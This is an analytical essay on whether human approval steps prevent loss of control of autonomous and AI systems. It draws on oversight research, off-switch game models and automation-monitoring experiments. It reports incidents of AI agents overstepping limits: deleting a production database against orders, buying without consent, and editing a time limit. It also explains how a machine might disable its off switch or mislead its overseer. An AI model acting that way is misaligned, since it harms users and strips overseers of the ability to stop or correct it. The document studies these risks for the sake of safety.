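# Whether keeping a human in the loop prevents loss of control of autonomous systems

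## What do "human in the loop" and "loss of control" mean?

A human in the loop is a person whose approval an automated system needs before it can take a given step. Laws, companies and armed forces rely on such people to prevent autonomous systems from doing serious harm. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes reliance on human oversight and control as nearly universal in AI governance. Whether that reliance is sound depends on what the person can do and what she has to prevent, and people use both "human in the loop" and "loss of control" in several senses.

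An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work towards a goal over many steps. A coding agent can read files, change code and run commands on a computer. Suppose, for example, that a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code, edits two files and reruns the test without pausing, because the developer has put those commands on a list of permitted ones, called an allowlist. If the agent then generates a command to delete a folder, which is not on the list, the program stops, shows the developer the command and waits for a yes or a no. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the typical safeguards at a leading AI developer from public documents. One of them is that commands outside the allowlist usually need a person's approval.

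The developer is in the loop for the deletion because the agent waits for her approval. For the permitted commands, she is on the loop if she is watching the screen, since the agent acts by itself but she can interrupt it. If she leaves it running while she goes to lunch, she is out of the loop for those commands, and anyone who reads the log that evening can only find out what happened. The same person can hold all three positions with the same agent within an hour, so a company that reports "a human in the loop" discloses little unless it also says which steps wait for approval.

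### Levels of automation

Long before coding agents existed, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a finer scale, with ten levels of automation, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and never intended the scale as a design guide.

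At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers options, and at level 3 it also suggests one of them. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, paraphrase level 4 as the computer selecting an action and the person choosing whether to perform it. At level 5 the computer carries out the action it selected once the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 onwards the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ in how much it reports afterwards. The developer facing the deletion prompt is at level 5, while "on the loop" corresponds roughly to level 6.

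Pilots and air traffic controllers have argued for years about whether an operator should stay in the loop. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, treats this as a question of which level of automation to choose. The level need not be the same throughout a system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that a machine can take over into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

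The coding agent gathers the information, analyses it and selects the command without human involvement. The person takes part only in the last function, and only for commands that are not on the list. She approves or rejects a deletion based on material the agent collected. If she has not read the code herself, her approval is a second opinion based on the same facts. Relying on that material also exposes her to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

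How well a person and a machine perform together also depends on which function the machine takes over, and more human involvement in a task evidently does not guarantee better control of it. In the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people who generated options jointly with the system did significantly worse than either people or the system generating them alone. When the system took over selecting among options, operators had a lighter workload and better situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next), but overall performance rose only slightly. AI researchers use the similar term "situational awareness" for a model's ability to use information about itself, such as the fact that it is being tested.

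### Where the phrase comes from

In control engineering, a loop is a circuit in which a controller acts on a process, receives information about the result, and acts again. Someone who flies an aircraft by hand or turns the valves of a chemical plant is part of that circuit. As computers took over the routine work, the operator became a supervisor, whose job a paper from HFES, the American society for human factors research, divides into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. With an experimental manipulator arm at MIT in the late 1970s, for example, the operator stored a string of commands, such as taking a nut off a bolt and dropping it in a box, and let the computer execute them. She could take the control stick at any moment or press a stop button that froze everything. In this tradition, the person is a reserve controller who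 must be able to take over the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, called leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions the "classic" approach.

In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person's job is instead to authorise force. They judge whether to fire at all, and are not expected to steer the missile. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report sorted weapons by whether a human must initiate the attack, can abort it, or has no part in it. Today's policy papers follow that division when they describe a human as in, on or out of the loop.

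In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen take Stanislav Petrov as their model. In 1983, Petrov's job in the Soviet Air Defence Forces was to alert the leadership if the data pointed to a nuclear attack. When the warning system signalled one, he correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. Leins and Kaspersen say he had 30 minutes to decide. They also argue that "in the loop" first meant an engineering requirement for someone who could halt the system, and that policymakers adopted "on the loop" to move people further away from it. The claim about policymakers is doubtful. The operator of the MIT arm was already watching a machine work by itself and stepping in occasionally, so the looser arrangement dates back at least to the engineering of the 1970s, even if policymakers later used the name for that purpose.

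Machine learning uses "human in the loop" in a third sense, for a person who helps build the system. She labels examples or corrects the model's answers, often in the cases where a human answer will improve the model most. Her influence may be large, but much of it comes before the system acts, and it doesn't let her stop a particular action later. A firm whose contractors grade a chatbot's answers during training can truthfully advertise a human in the loop even if nobody can stop the chatbot.

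### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight by when a person or mechanism acts, and in what capacity. Control, as they define it, is part of running the system, takes place before or during operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either comes after the event or belongs to management and policy, and it works through detection, repair and incentives for the future. A weekly audit of the agent's logs is oversight. For control, they adopt an older definition from the literature on company boards, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", which fits the deletion prompt well.

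A person on the loop exercises some oversight and some control. Manheim and Homewood class the person's watching as active oversight, which can prevent harm only if it triggers some form of control, such as a working stop button. They are equally critical of arrangements in which a person's job is to approve decisions the computer has in effect already made, which they see as a veneer of human oversight on an automated process.

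Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control and oversight depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn. In their example, a human inspector stands at the end of an automated production line. If the system is the line alone, the inspector oversees it from outside; if the system includes her, she is part of its control. The same applies to a colleague who must review the coding agent's changes before they enter the company's software. Manheim and Homewood accept this and leave the choice to management, so long as management writes down what the supervision is for and how it works. The distinction is therefore less tidy than it first looks, but it still separates the person who can prevent a harm from the person who can only learn of it. Many writers ignore it and use "human oversight" for watching, checking, correcting and stopping an automated system, whether a person or an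 organisation does it. Manheim and Homewood call all of this "supervision".

### How much has to go wrong

Definitions of loss of control differ even more. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft has departed from its intended flightpath, which a pilot may be able to correct. For AI, the mildest of the influential definitions comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Taken literally, that has happened many times. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, gives two cases. In one, a coding agent wiped an entire production database after its user had explicitly forbidden any changes. In the other, OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when its user had told it only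 to find the cheapest option.

OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before purchases and other irreversible actions, but in this case it did not ask. The approval step existed only as behaviour that training had made likely. An allowlist that ordinary software enforces from outside the model is a different kind of barrier, although people describe both as asking for permission.

Stix and colleagues classify both cases as "deviation", meaning some harm or inconvenience that is easily contained, and not as loss of control. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but people can contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about 1.4 billion dollars of economic damage, a figure they adapted from a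 2011 United States government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. To see how other authors use the term, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which 12 were concrete enough to estimate the damage. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict. They infer that the term does not cover small events.

That inference deserves limited weight because people who write scenarios about losing control of AI have little reason to write about ones that cause minor economic damage. The scheme has two dimensions, severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same economic estimate for both. Their graph therefore cannot show a small harm that nobody can stop, or an enormous one that ends quickly.

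The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with expert advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition had said "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether loss of control included cases where recovery was costly but feasible. The new wording includes them. The report also describes a separate, passive form, in which people's control fades because they rely on AI for so many decisions, without any system evading them. A developer who approves every prompt without reading it is doing something similar on a small scale.

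Carlucci and colleagues add a time limit. They study AI agents working inside an AI company, and they say control is lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. By this test, whether engineers lost control when the agent wiped the database depends on whether they can restore the data from backups before the damage becomes serious, even though the agent's action is the same either way.

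Under this definition, generalized beyond one company, loss of control is a state in which people can no longer constrain, reverse or halt a system in time to prevent serious harm. It is the most useful of the four definitions for judging a human in the loop because it specifies what a person would have to do and by when. Someone still has to decide which harms are serious, and the moment of loss can be hard to date. Stix and colleagues warn of a "creeping problem", in which people may already be on course for a disaster before any damage appears.

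### The weak claim and the strong claim

Supporters of keeping a human in the loop may be making the weak claim that it reduces the risk of loss of control, or the strong claim that it reliably prevents loss of control.

Petrov's decision is evidence for the weak claim but gives little support to the strong one, which must hold for other people on other nights, with less than half an hour to think. The weak claim is not true by definition, since a human in the loop can be useless or even harmful, depending on the design, as Manheim and Homewood note. For example, a manager who trusts the approval step may remove a more effective safeguard.

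"Reliably" here means that the person stops the dangerous step nearly every time, even late in the day, when the request looks like the hundred harmless ones before it. Manheim and Homewood hold that whoever deploys the system must show how keeping a person in the loop deals with a particular risk. How much proof is needed depends on which claim the deployment relies on. A company that adds an approval prompt to a sandbox, backups and automatic limits needs only the weak claim, but it needs the strong claim if its justification for giving an agent access to something dangerous is that a person has to approve each step.

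## What must be true for a person to be able to stop an autonomous system?

Suppose the coding agent has generated a command that would delete a folder the company needs. The developer can prevent the loss only if five conditions hold. She must see the command, understand it well enough to recognise the danger, have both the authority and the will to refuse it, and act before the deletion becomes irreversible. The agent must also stop when she tells it to. If any one of these conditions fails, the company loses the folder.

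### The five conditions

The developer sees the deletion only because the program shows it to her. Commands on the allowlist run without a prompt, and one of them may do the same damage, for instance by starting a test script that empties the folder. Too much information can also hide an action. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to find the answer. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

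To understand the command, she has to know what is in the folder, what depends on it and what will happen if she refuses. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, require only enough knowledge to reduce the risk, not perfect knowledge. Sometimes very little is enough, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that intervention need not wait for a complete explanation. A reviewer who rejects everything she finds unclear can be safe with a fairly poor understanding, but she will also block a lot of useful work, and someone will probably tell her eventually to be less careful.

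To stop an autonomous system, a person needs the authority to do so and the will to use it. A junior employee may have a stop button on her screen that her manager has told her never to press. Someone else may have full authority but not use it, because she fears the consequences of a false alarm or has stopped paying attention. Sterz and colleagues note that overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may not be able to prevent people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though a more satisfying job could make good intentions more likely. Organisations can lose the will too. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a hospital or bank with no workable alternative to an AI system may find it very hard to switch the system off, even if it keeps the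 legal authority and physical access to do so.

The person also has to act quickly enough, and how quickly depends on the harm. A deleted folder may be recoverable from a backup for a month, while a payment can become impossible to recover within seconds.

Even a timely, well-founded objection achieves nothing if the system ignores it. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, cites details from Fortune about what is apparently the database deletion that Stix and colleagues describe. The user had written his key limits in capital letters, but on the ninth day the agent still deleted 1,206 records of executives. Those limits were only text in the agent's input. Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence a system, such as a broken stop button. Even a working button may not be enough, because stopping one program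 does not stop the wider process if other copies keep running or if people and other software have already acted on its output.

### Other lists, and a laboratory

Passi and Singh say effective oversight has four components: knowing what the system can and cannot do, observing its actions, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time when it fails. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person's oversight is effective if and only if she has causal power, sufficient knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), self-control and fitting intentions. These lists overlap with the five conditions roughly as follows.

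| Condition | Passi and Singh | Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| She sees the action | Observation | Epistemic access |
| She understands it | Knowledge | Epistemic access |
| She has the authority and the will to object | No component; they ask employers to grant authority | Self-control and fitting intentions |
| She acts in time | Timely intervention | No separate entry; implied by causal power |
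| The system obeys | Control | Causal power |

Passi and Singh's list mainly lacks the will to object. They assume the user wants the work done properly, which is reasonable for a scientist checking her own results but less so for a contractor whose pay depends on how many actions she approves. The list is better on how its components depend on one another. They argue that intervention requires the other three, because "a pause button does not help" a user who can't tell when to press it. In the products they studied, builders had concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

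Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three of their conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It follows that someone who has good intentions but still cannot oversee the system effectively is not morally responsible for the harm, regardless of the terms of her contract. Passi and Singh similarly criticize "moral crumple zones", researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped.

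Passi and Singh's evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory, and the fieldnotes they cite date from October to December 2025. Biologists and computer scientists there test coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. They run the agents under fixed conditions and examine the outputs and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents work.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved while a small LED was on and while it was off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file whose values fell within the permitted tolerance, and the researchers at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher,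 whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Another task was to label each moment of a fly's walk as stance, with the leg on the ground, or swing, with the leg in the air. Ryo can check the labels quickly by plotting the positions of the left and right leg tips, which should move in opposite phase when a fly is walking. A second plot shows whether the leg's speed is above the cutoff for swing. But Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so if an agent passes data between them without allowing for this, every label can be off by one frame. The code still runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible.

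The team also disagreed about how much of the method to put into the agent's instructions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent. In a small experiment, the agent did a little worse with sparse instructions, but the detailed version cost more to run. Anyone who tries to control an agent in advance has a similar problem. She can forbid only the mistakes she has thought of, and writing them all down uses up the time the agent was supposed to save.

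The fieldwork covers one laboratory and gives no failure rates. The errors were harmless because the team could run the task again. The fly case is still useful evidence because the reviewers were experts with access to the logs and no deadline, yet they initially accepted a result that the agent had reached by the wrong method. A developer facing a deletion prompt has less information and less time.

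### Why the conditions multiply

If each of the five conditions holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold together about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The safeguard would then let through almost a quarter of the dangerous actions, even though each condition rarely fails.

Independence is a strong assumption, since a tired reviewer may miss the action, misunderstand it and react too slowly on the same occasions. Without that assumption, the person's success rate could be anywhere from 75%, if no two failures ever coincide, to 95%, if they all do. The independent case is therefore close to the worst one. If each 95% is the success rate among cases where the earlier conditions already held, the product is exact without assuming independence.

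A bigger worry is that the 95% may be an average over ordinary days, which is a poor guide to the unfamiliar situations in which a dangerous action is most likely. How often people actually notice errors has to be measured in experiments.

The chance of missing at least one dangerous action also grows with the number of dangerous actions. A reviewer who catches 99% of them has about a 37% chance of catching all of 100, since 0.99 to the power of 100 is 0.366. To have a 95% chance of catching all 100, she would need to miss no more than about one in 2,000. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, an agent will take about 100 dangerous actions in its first 100,000, and a company running many agents will reach that number sooner.

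Misses may cluster here too. A reviewer who misses several actions on one bad afternoon and none for the rest of the year has a better chance of a perfect record than the calculation gives, but her failures are worse because several misses come together. Catching 77% or 99% of dangerous actions greatly reduces risk, which easily supports the weak claim. If a single miss can cause irreversible harm, however, neither rate supports the strong claim for long.

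### The time condition

The time condition can be written as an inequality:

detection time + decision time + execution time < time until the harm is irreversible

All four intervals need a common starting point, the moment when the danger first becomes detectable. Detection ends when the person knows that something may be wrong. Decision covers understanding the problem and, if necessary, getting permission. Execution lasts until the system has stopped, so it includes the braking distance of a car and the time needed to revoke an agent's passwords on every machine.

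*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the timings of a March 2018 collision in which a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian. The system first registered her 5.6 seconds before impact and spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying her as various other things. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but first warned the human operator only 0.2 seconds before. Human reaction time is about 0.2 seconds, so anyone relying on the warning would have had no time left to brake. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

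Suppose the car had sounded the alarm when it first registered an object, and that an operator needs 1.5 seconds to look up, recognise the situation and decide. That would have left about four seconds to brake or steer. Whether the same person can satisfy the inequality can therefore depend on when the machine passes on what it has detected. An operator watching the road could also have responded without an alarm, but this one had been looking down since about six seconds before impact.

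The fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019 was much slower. The cathedral's detection system, which involved no AI, promptly alerted the monitoring office to a fire but did not give its exact location. An employee on his third day in the job phoned a guard, who had to make a six-minute climb to the attic to check. The guard went up the wrong staircase, to the attic of the adjacent sacristy. The employee then called his manager instead of the fire brigade and could not reach him at first. By the time the guard reached the right attic, the fire was raging. The call to the fire brigade came more than 30 minutes after the first detection.

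In the Uber case, the operator who waited for a warning had too little time to intervene. At Notre-Dame, the people involved had a long time to act but used it up, because a vague message made the danger hard to locate and an inexperienced employee did not feel able to call the fire brigade on his own. A person can therefore be too late even when the harm develops slowly. The five conditions are also not really independent, because poor understanding and uncertain authority both make people slower to decide.

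A person in the loop has an advantage here over a person on the loop, because an approval step effectively removes the time limit. The coding agent does not carry out the deletion until the developer answers, so she can take an hour to decide. This works only where waiting is harmless. If the agent is trying to block an attack on the company's network, the harm continues while she reads. Where waiting is merely expensive, she will be under pressure to answer quickly, which limits her time again.

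Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar inequality over a longer timescale. If a company changes its AI systems faster than it can assess the changes and adapt its safeguards, the people monitoring the systems may be using procedures designed for an earlier version. They acknowledge that this does not show control has failed, because the old restrictions may still cover the new system, or the company can postpone deployment.

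### What the person can change

Even a person who intervenes in time can change only what the arrangement lets her change. Chiodo and colleagues make this precise using the oracle machine from the theory of computation, a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source, and continue with the answer. They treat the human as that source, or oracle. They count a question as real only if the answer can lead to at least two different outputs, and stopping the program does not count as an output. This gives three types of arrangement, which they illustrate with a route planner.

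In trivial monitoring, the person has no real questions to answer. The planner shows the driver one route, which she can follow or ignore. She can stop the program but can't influence what it computes. Formally, the program on its own defines a total function, meaning that it has a fixed output for every input.

In an endpoint action, the person answers exactly one real question, at the end of the program, and that answer is the output. For example, a route planner offers the fastest route, the most economical one and so on, and the driver picks one. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a program turns a problem into a single question for an oracle and returns the oracle's answer unchanged.

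In an involved interaction, the program asks more than one real question, with no limit fixed in advance. For example, the driver says she wants to visit her sibling, and the planner asks when she is travelling and what she has to bring. The planner may then propose a train or a different day. This is a Turing reduction, in which the program can query the oracle repeatedly and use each answer in its next calculation.

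By these definitions, a developer who can only allow or abort the agent's work is a trivial monitor, although ordinary usage would put her in the loop. If the agent responds to a refusal by looking for another way to fix the test, her answer does change what happens next, and she has more influence than the yes-or-no prompt suggests. (She may not like the other way any better.)

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the person the most chances to notice a problem and use her own judgement. But it also makes the process harder to predict and responsibility for the result harder to assign. A person is also far from being an oracle. In their mathematics, answering twenty yes-or-no questions in a row is computationally equivalent to making one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (more than a million) options, but a person can manage only the questions.

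They also admit that their types are hard to verify in practice. It is fairly easy to show that a human is in the loop, but much harder to show how much she will actually have to do. A developer could build a system that asks her an important-looking question and then ignores her answer.

For loss of control, the word "trivial" is misleading, because a person who can only stop the program may still prevent the worst outcome, as Chiodo and colleagues recognise in a footnote. The formalisation is useful for showing how little an approval may change, but it cannot show whether a person can prevent a harm, because it leaves out two of the conditions. The oracle answers instantly, so time plays no role, and the machine halts by definition as soon as the person writes the stop symbol.

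### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch if it can, because it cannot achieve the goal once someone has turned it off. This is true even if the machine has no survival instinct. Soares and colleagues (2015) tried adding to the machine's goal so that it would accept being switched off. At best, this made the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

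*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that aims to maximise value for a human but is uncertain what she values. The machine moves first. It can take a proposed action immediately, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 that the action is worth +10 to the human and 0.4 that it is worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine waits, a faultless human allows the action when it is good and presses the off switch when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Leaving the switch working is therefore worth 4 more than acting immediately, because the human's decision gives the machine information it lacked.

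Suppose the human errs with probability e, so she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting for her decision is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e. This is more than 2, the value of acting without waiting, only while e is below 0.4. Above that, the machine estimates that it would serve her better by bypassing her.

The 0.4 follows from a general rule. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the machine favours acting, it gains by deferring only if the human's probability of error is lower than its own probability of being wrong. A machine that is 95% sure of a good outcome therefore gains by deferring only to a human who errs less than 5% of the time. A larger possible loss raises this limit. If the loss were 100 instead of 10, while the possible gain stayed at 10, the same machine would gain by deferring to a human who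 errs up to about 34% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general versions. With a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the machine considers both good and bad outcomes possible. If the machine is certain, it has reason to wait only when the human is perfectly rational. For a machine whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

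Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value rises, E[π′] is the average of π′ over the machine's belief, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains from her judgement, and the second is what it would lose if she pressed the switch at random.

Sometimes the machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Making the machine as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem either, because it would defer readily but be of little use. In their simulations, this loss of value grew when the machine had more actions to choose from.

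The result rests on many assumptions. The machine must be maximising the human's value, and its estimates of her values and error rate must be reasonable. She must know roughly what the action is worth. Waiting must have no downside, there must be only one decision, and her choice must be the machine's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this last assumption an important limitation. If the machine could learn her preferences in some other way, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn them, and then decide for itself.

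Later work has relaxed several of these assumptions, mostly with discouraging results. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the machine information that the human lacks. Even with a perfectly rational human, the best policy for the pair sometimes has the machine avoid shutdown. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can even make the machine defer less. This is a serious objection, because an agent that has just read the code will often know things about it that the developer does not. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) is more favourable to the original idea. It confirms that, when the human has limited rationality, the machine must be uncertain if it is to leave the switch alone, but this does not make uncertainty sufficient. The model also assumes a shared starting belief, which the paper describes as unlikely in practice.

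A mistake in the machine's design is harder to deal with. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which examines the broader class of models that includes the game, shows that a machine with a sign error in its representation of human values may ignore a command to shut down. People most need the switch when the machine has the wrong values, but in that case the argument that the machine will respect the switch may no longer apply.

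The machine could also influence the person instead of interfering with the switch. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) discusses a stricter standard by Carey and Everitt, "shutdown instructability", which rules out inappropriate influence on the decision to shut the machine down. In terms of the five conditions, an agent that gives the developer a misleading description of the folder ensures that she never objects, without having to disobey her.

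*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises it satisfy all five criteria of corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction and shutdown) across all environments of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut down and receive zero reward from then on, or tamper with its own reward to make it permanently higher. The result shows that a single reward is the wrong way to build a stoppable machine, not that such a machine is impossible.

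This game shows what would give an ideally rational machine a reason to obey, but it is not evidence that any particular agent will. Today's coding agents are not built as players of the game, and nobody can inspect an agent to find the probability it assigns to being wrong. Passi and Singh describe Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", a system for automating research. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

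## How often do people notice when automation is wrong?

In experiments, people supervising an automated system have caught from about a third to more than 80% of its failures, depending on what else they had to do and how the system had behaved until then. People doing the same work without automation sometimes caught nearly all of the same events. Bainbridge's earlier paper, *Ironies of Automation*, gives most of the reasons for this gap.

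### The argument of "Ironies of Automation"

Bainbridge describes a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. But designers also make mistakes, some of which cause trouble in operation. Operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. They usually have to watch the automatic system and either take over when it goes wrong or call someone who can.

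Taking over from automation requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automatic controls may perform like a beginner. If the process starts to swing, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged the adjustment. Since she takes over mainly when something has gone wrong, she needs more skill than an ordinary manual operator.

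An operator's knowledge of the plant fades when she rarely uses it, because people best remember what they use often. Classroom teaching without practice doesn't replace that regular use. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one, but someone who has to act within seconds must rely on very little information.

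Bainbridge thinks people are bad at monitoring automation. She cites laboratory work showing that nobody can keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to detect problems, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not guarantee their attention, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

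If a computer decides faster than its operator can and takes more factors into account, she cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if a company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, her judgement is a poor test of them. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a computer "an impossible task".

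Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training. She suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using simulators where that is impractical, although simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. For failures that develop within seconds, she calls for a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she argues that they should not build the process.

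Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by other people's studies, and the operators it describes mostly have to keep a plant running or an aircraft flying. A developer who refuses an agent's command doesn't have to take over immediately, so losing manual skill matters less to her. She still needs to understand the code and judge a system that may be better at the task than she is. Bainbridge also grants that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, which favours requiring approval wherever waiting is harmless. Almost 30 years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist, in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012).

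### Watching for something rare

The half-hour limit comes from *Researches on the Measurement of Human Performance* (Mackworth, 1950), which followed wartime work on why radar operators missed signals. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps. The pointer made a double jump about 12 times in each half-hour, and participants had to press a key when they saw one. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each of the later ones.

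This is a substantial decline, but people still caught nearly three quarters of the signals after two hours. They had not stopped monitoring, so Bainbridge's "impossible" is too strong for these results. However, the double jumps came every two or three minutes, which is more often than a machine that usually works properly would do something dangerous, and people miss more signals when signals are rarer.

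Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) measured how often people miss rare targets in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Participants looked for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a simple version of screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. The tools were no harder to see at 1%, but people had learned that there was rarely one to find, so they gave up searching sooner.

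Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many of these misses came from pressing the wrong key. After hundreds of images without a target, people press "no" so quickly that they sometimes do so just as they see one. When Fleck and Mitroff let participants correct their previous answer, most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) replied with harder searches, in which people still missed rare targets even when they could correct their answers. The chance to correct an answer evidently helps, but only when the person has seen the target and the action can be undone, so it would not help a developer who has just approved an irreversible deletion.

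If one action in a thousand is dangerous, as in the coding agent example, dangerous actions are ten times rarer than the rarest tools in Wolfe's experiment. Reviewers could miss more than 30% of them, although we can't determine how often people overlook a bad command from how often they miss objects in pictures. Employers can make targets more common by planting test cases among the real ones.

### When the machine is usually right

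People often monitor a machine while doing other work, and they know that the machine is monitoring too. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a simple flight simulation. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks, while the computer watched four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of position. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, and the computer was programmed to miss some of them. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

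In the constant group, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half the participants and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. In the variable group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Averaged over the experiment, the computer was equally reliable for both groups.

Participants in the variable group caught about 82% of the failures, compared with about 33% in the constant group. The difference was not significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in every later block. Near the end, the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring for 20 minutes. The constant group, which had got used to steady automation, improved but never reached the variable group's level.

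Researchers use the term automation complacency for monitoring a system too little because you assume it is working. A second experiment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) qualifies the finding considerably. People who had only the gauges to watch caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. Monitoring was worse when people also had manual work to do. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise reports that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. This is reassuring for someone whose only job is oversight, provided that the shift is short, because Mackworth's participants also had only one thing to watch and their detection declined over time.

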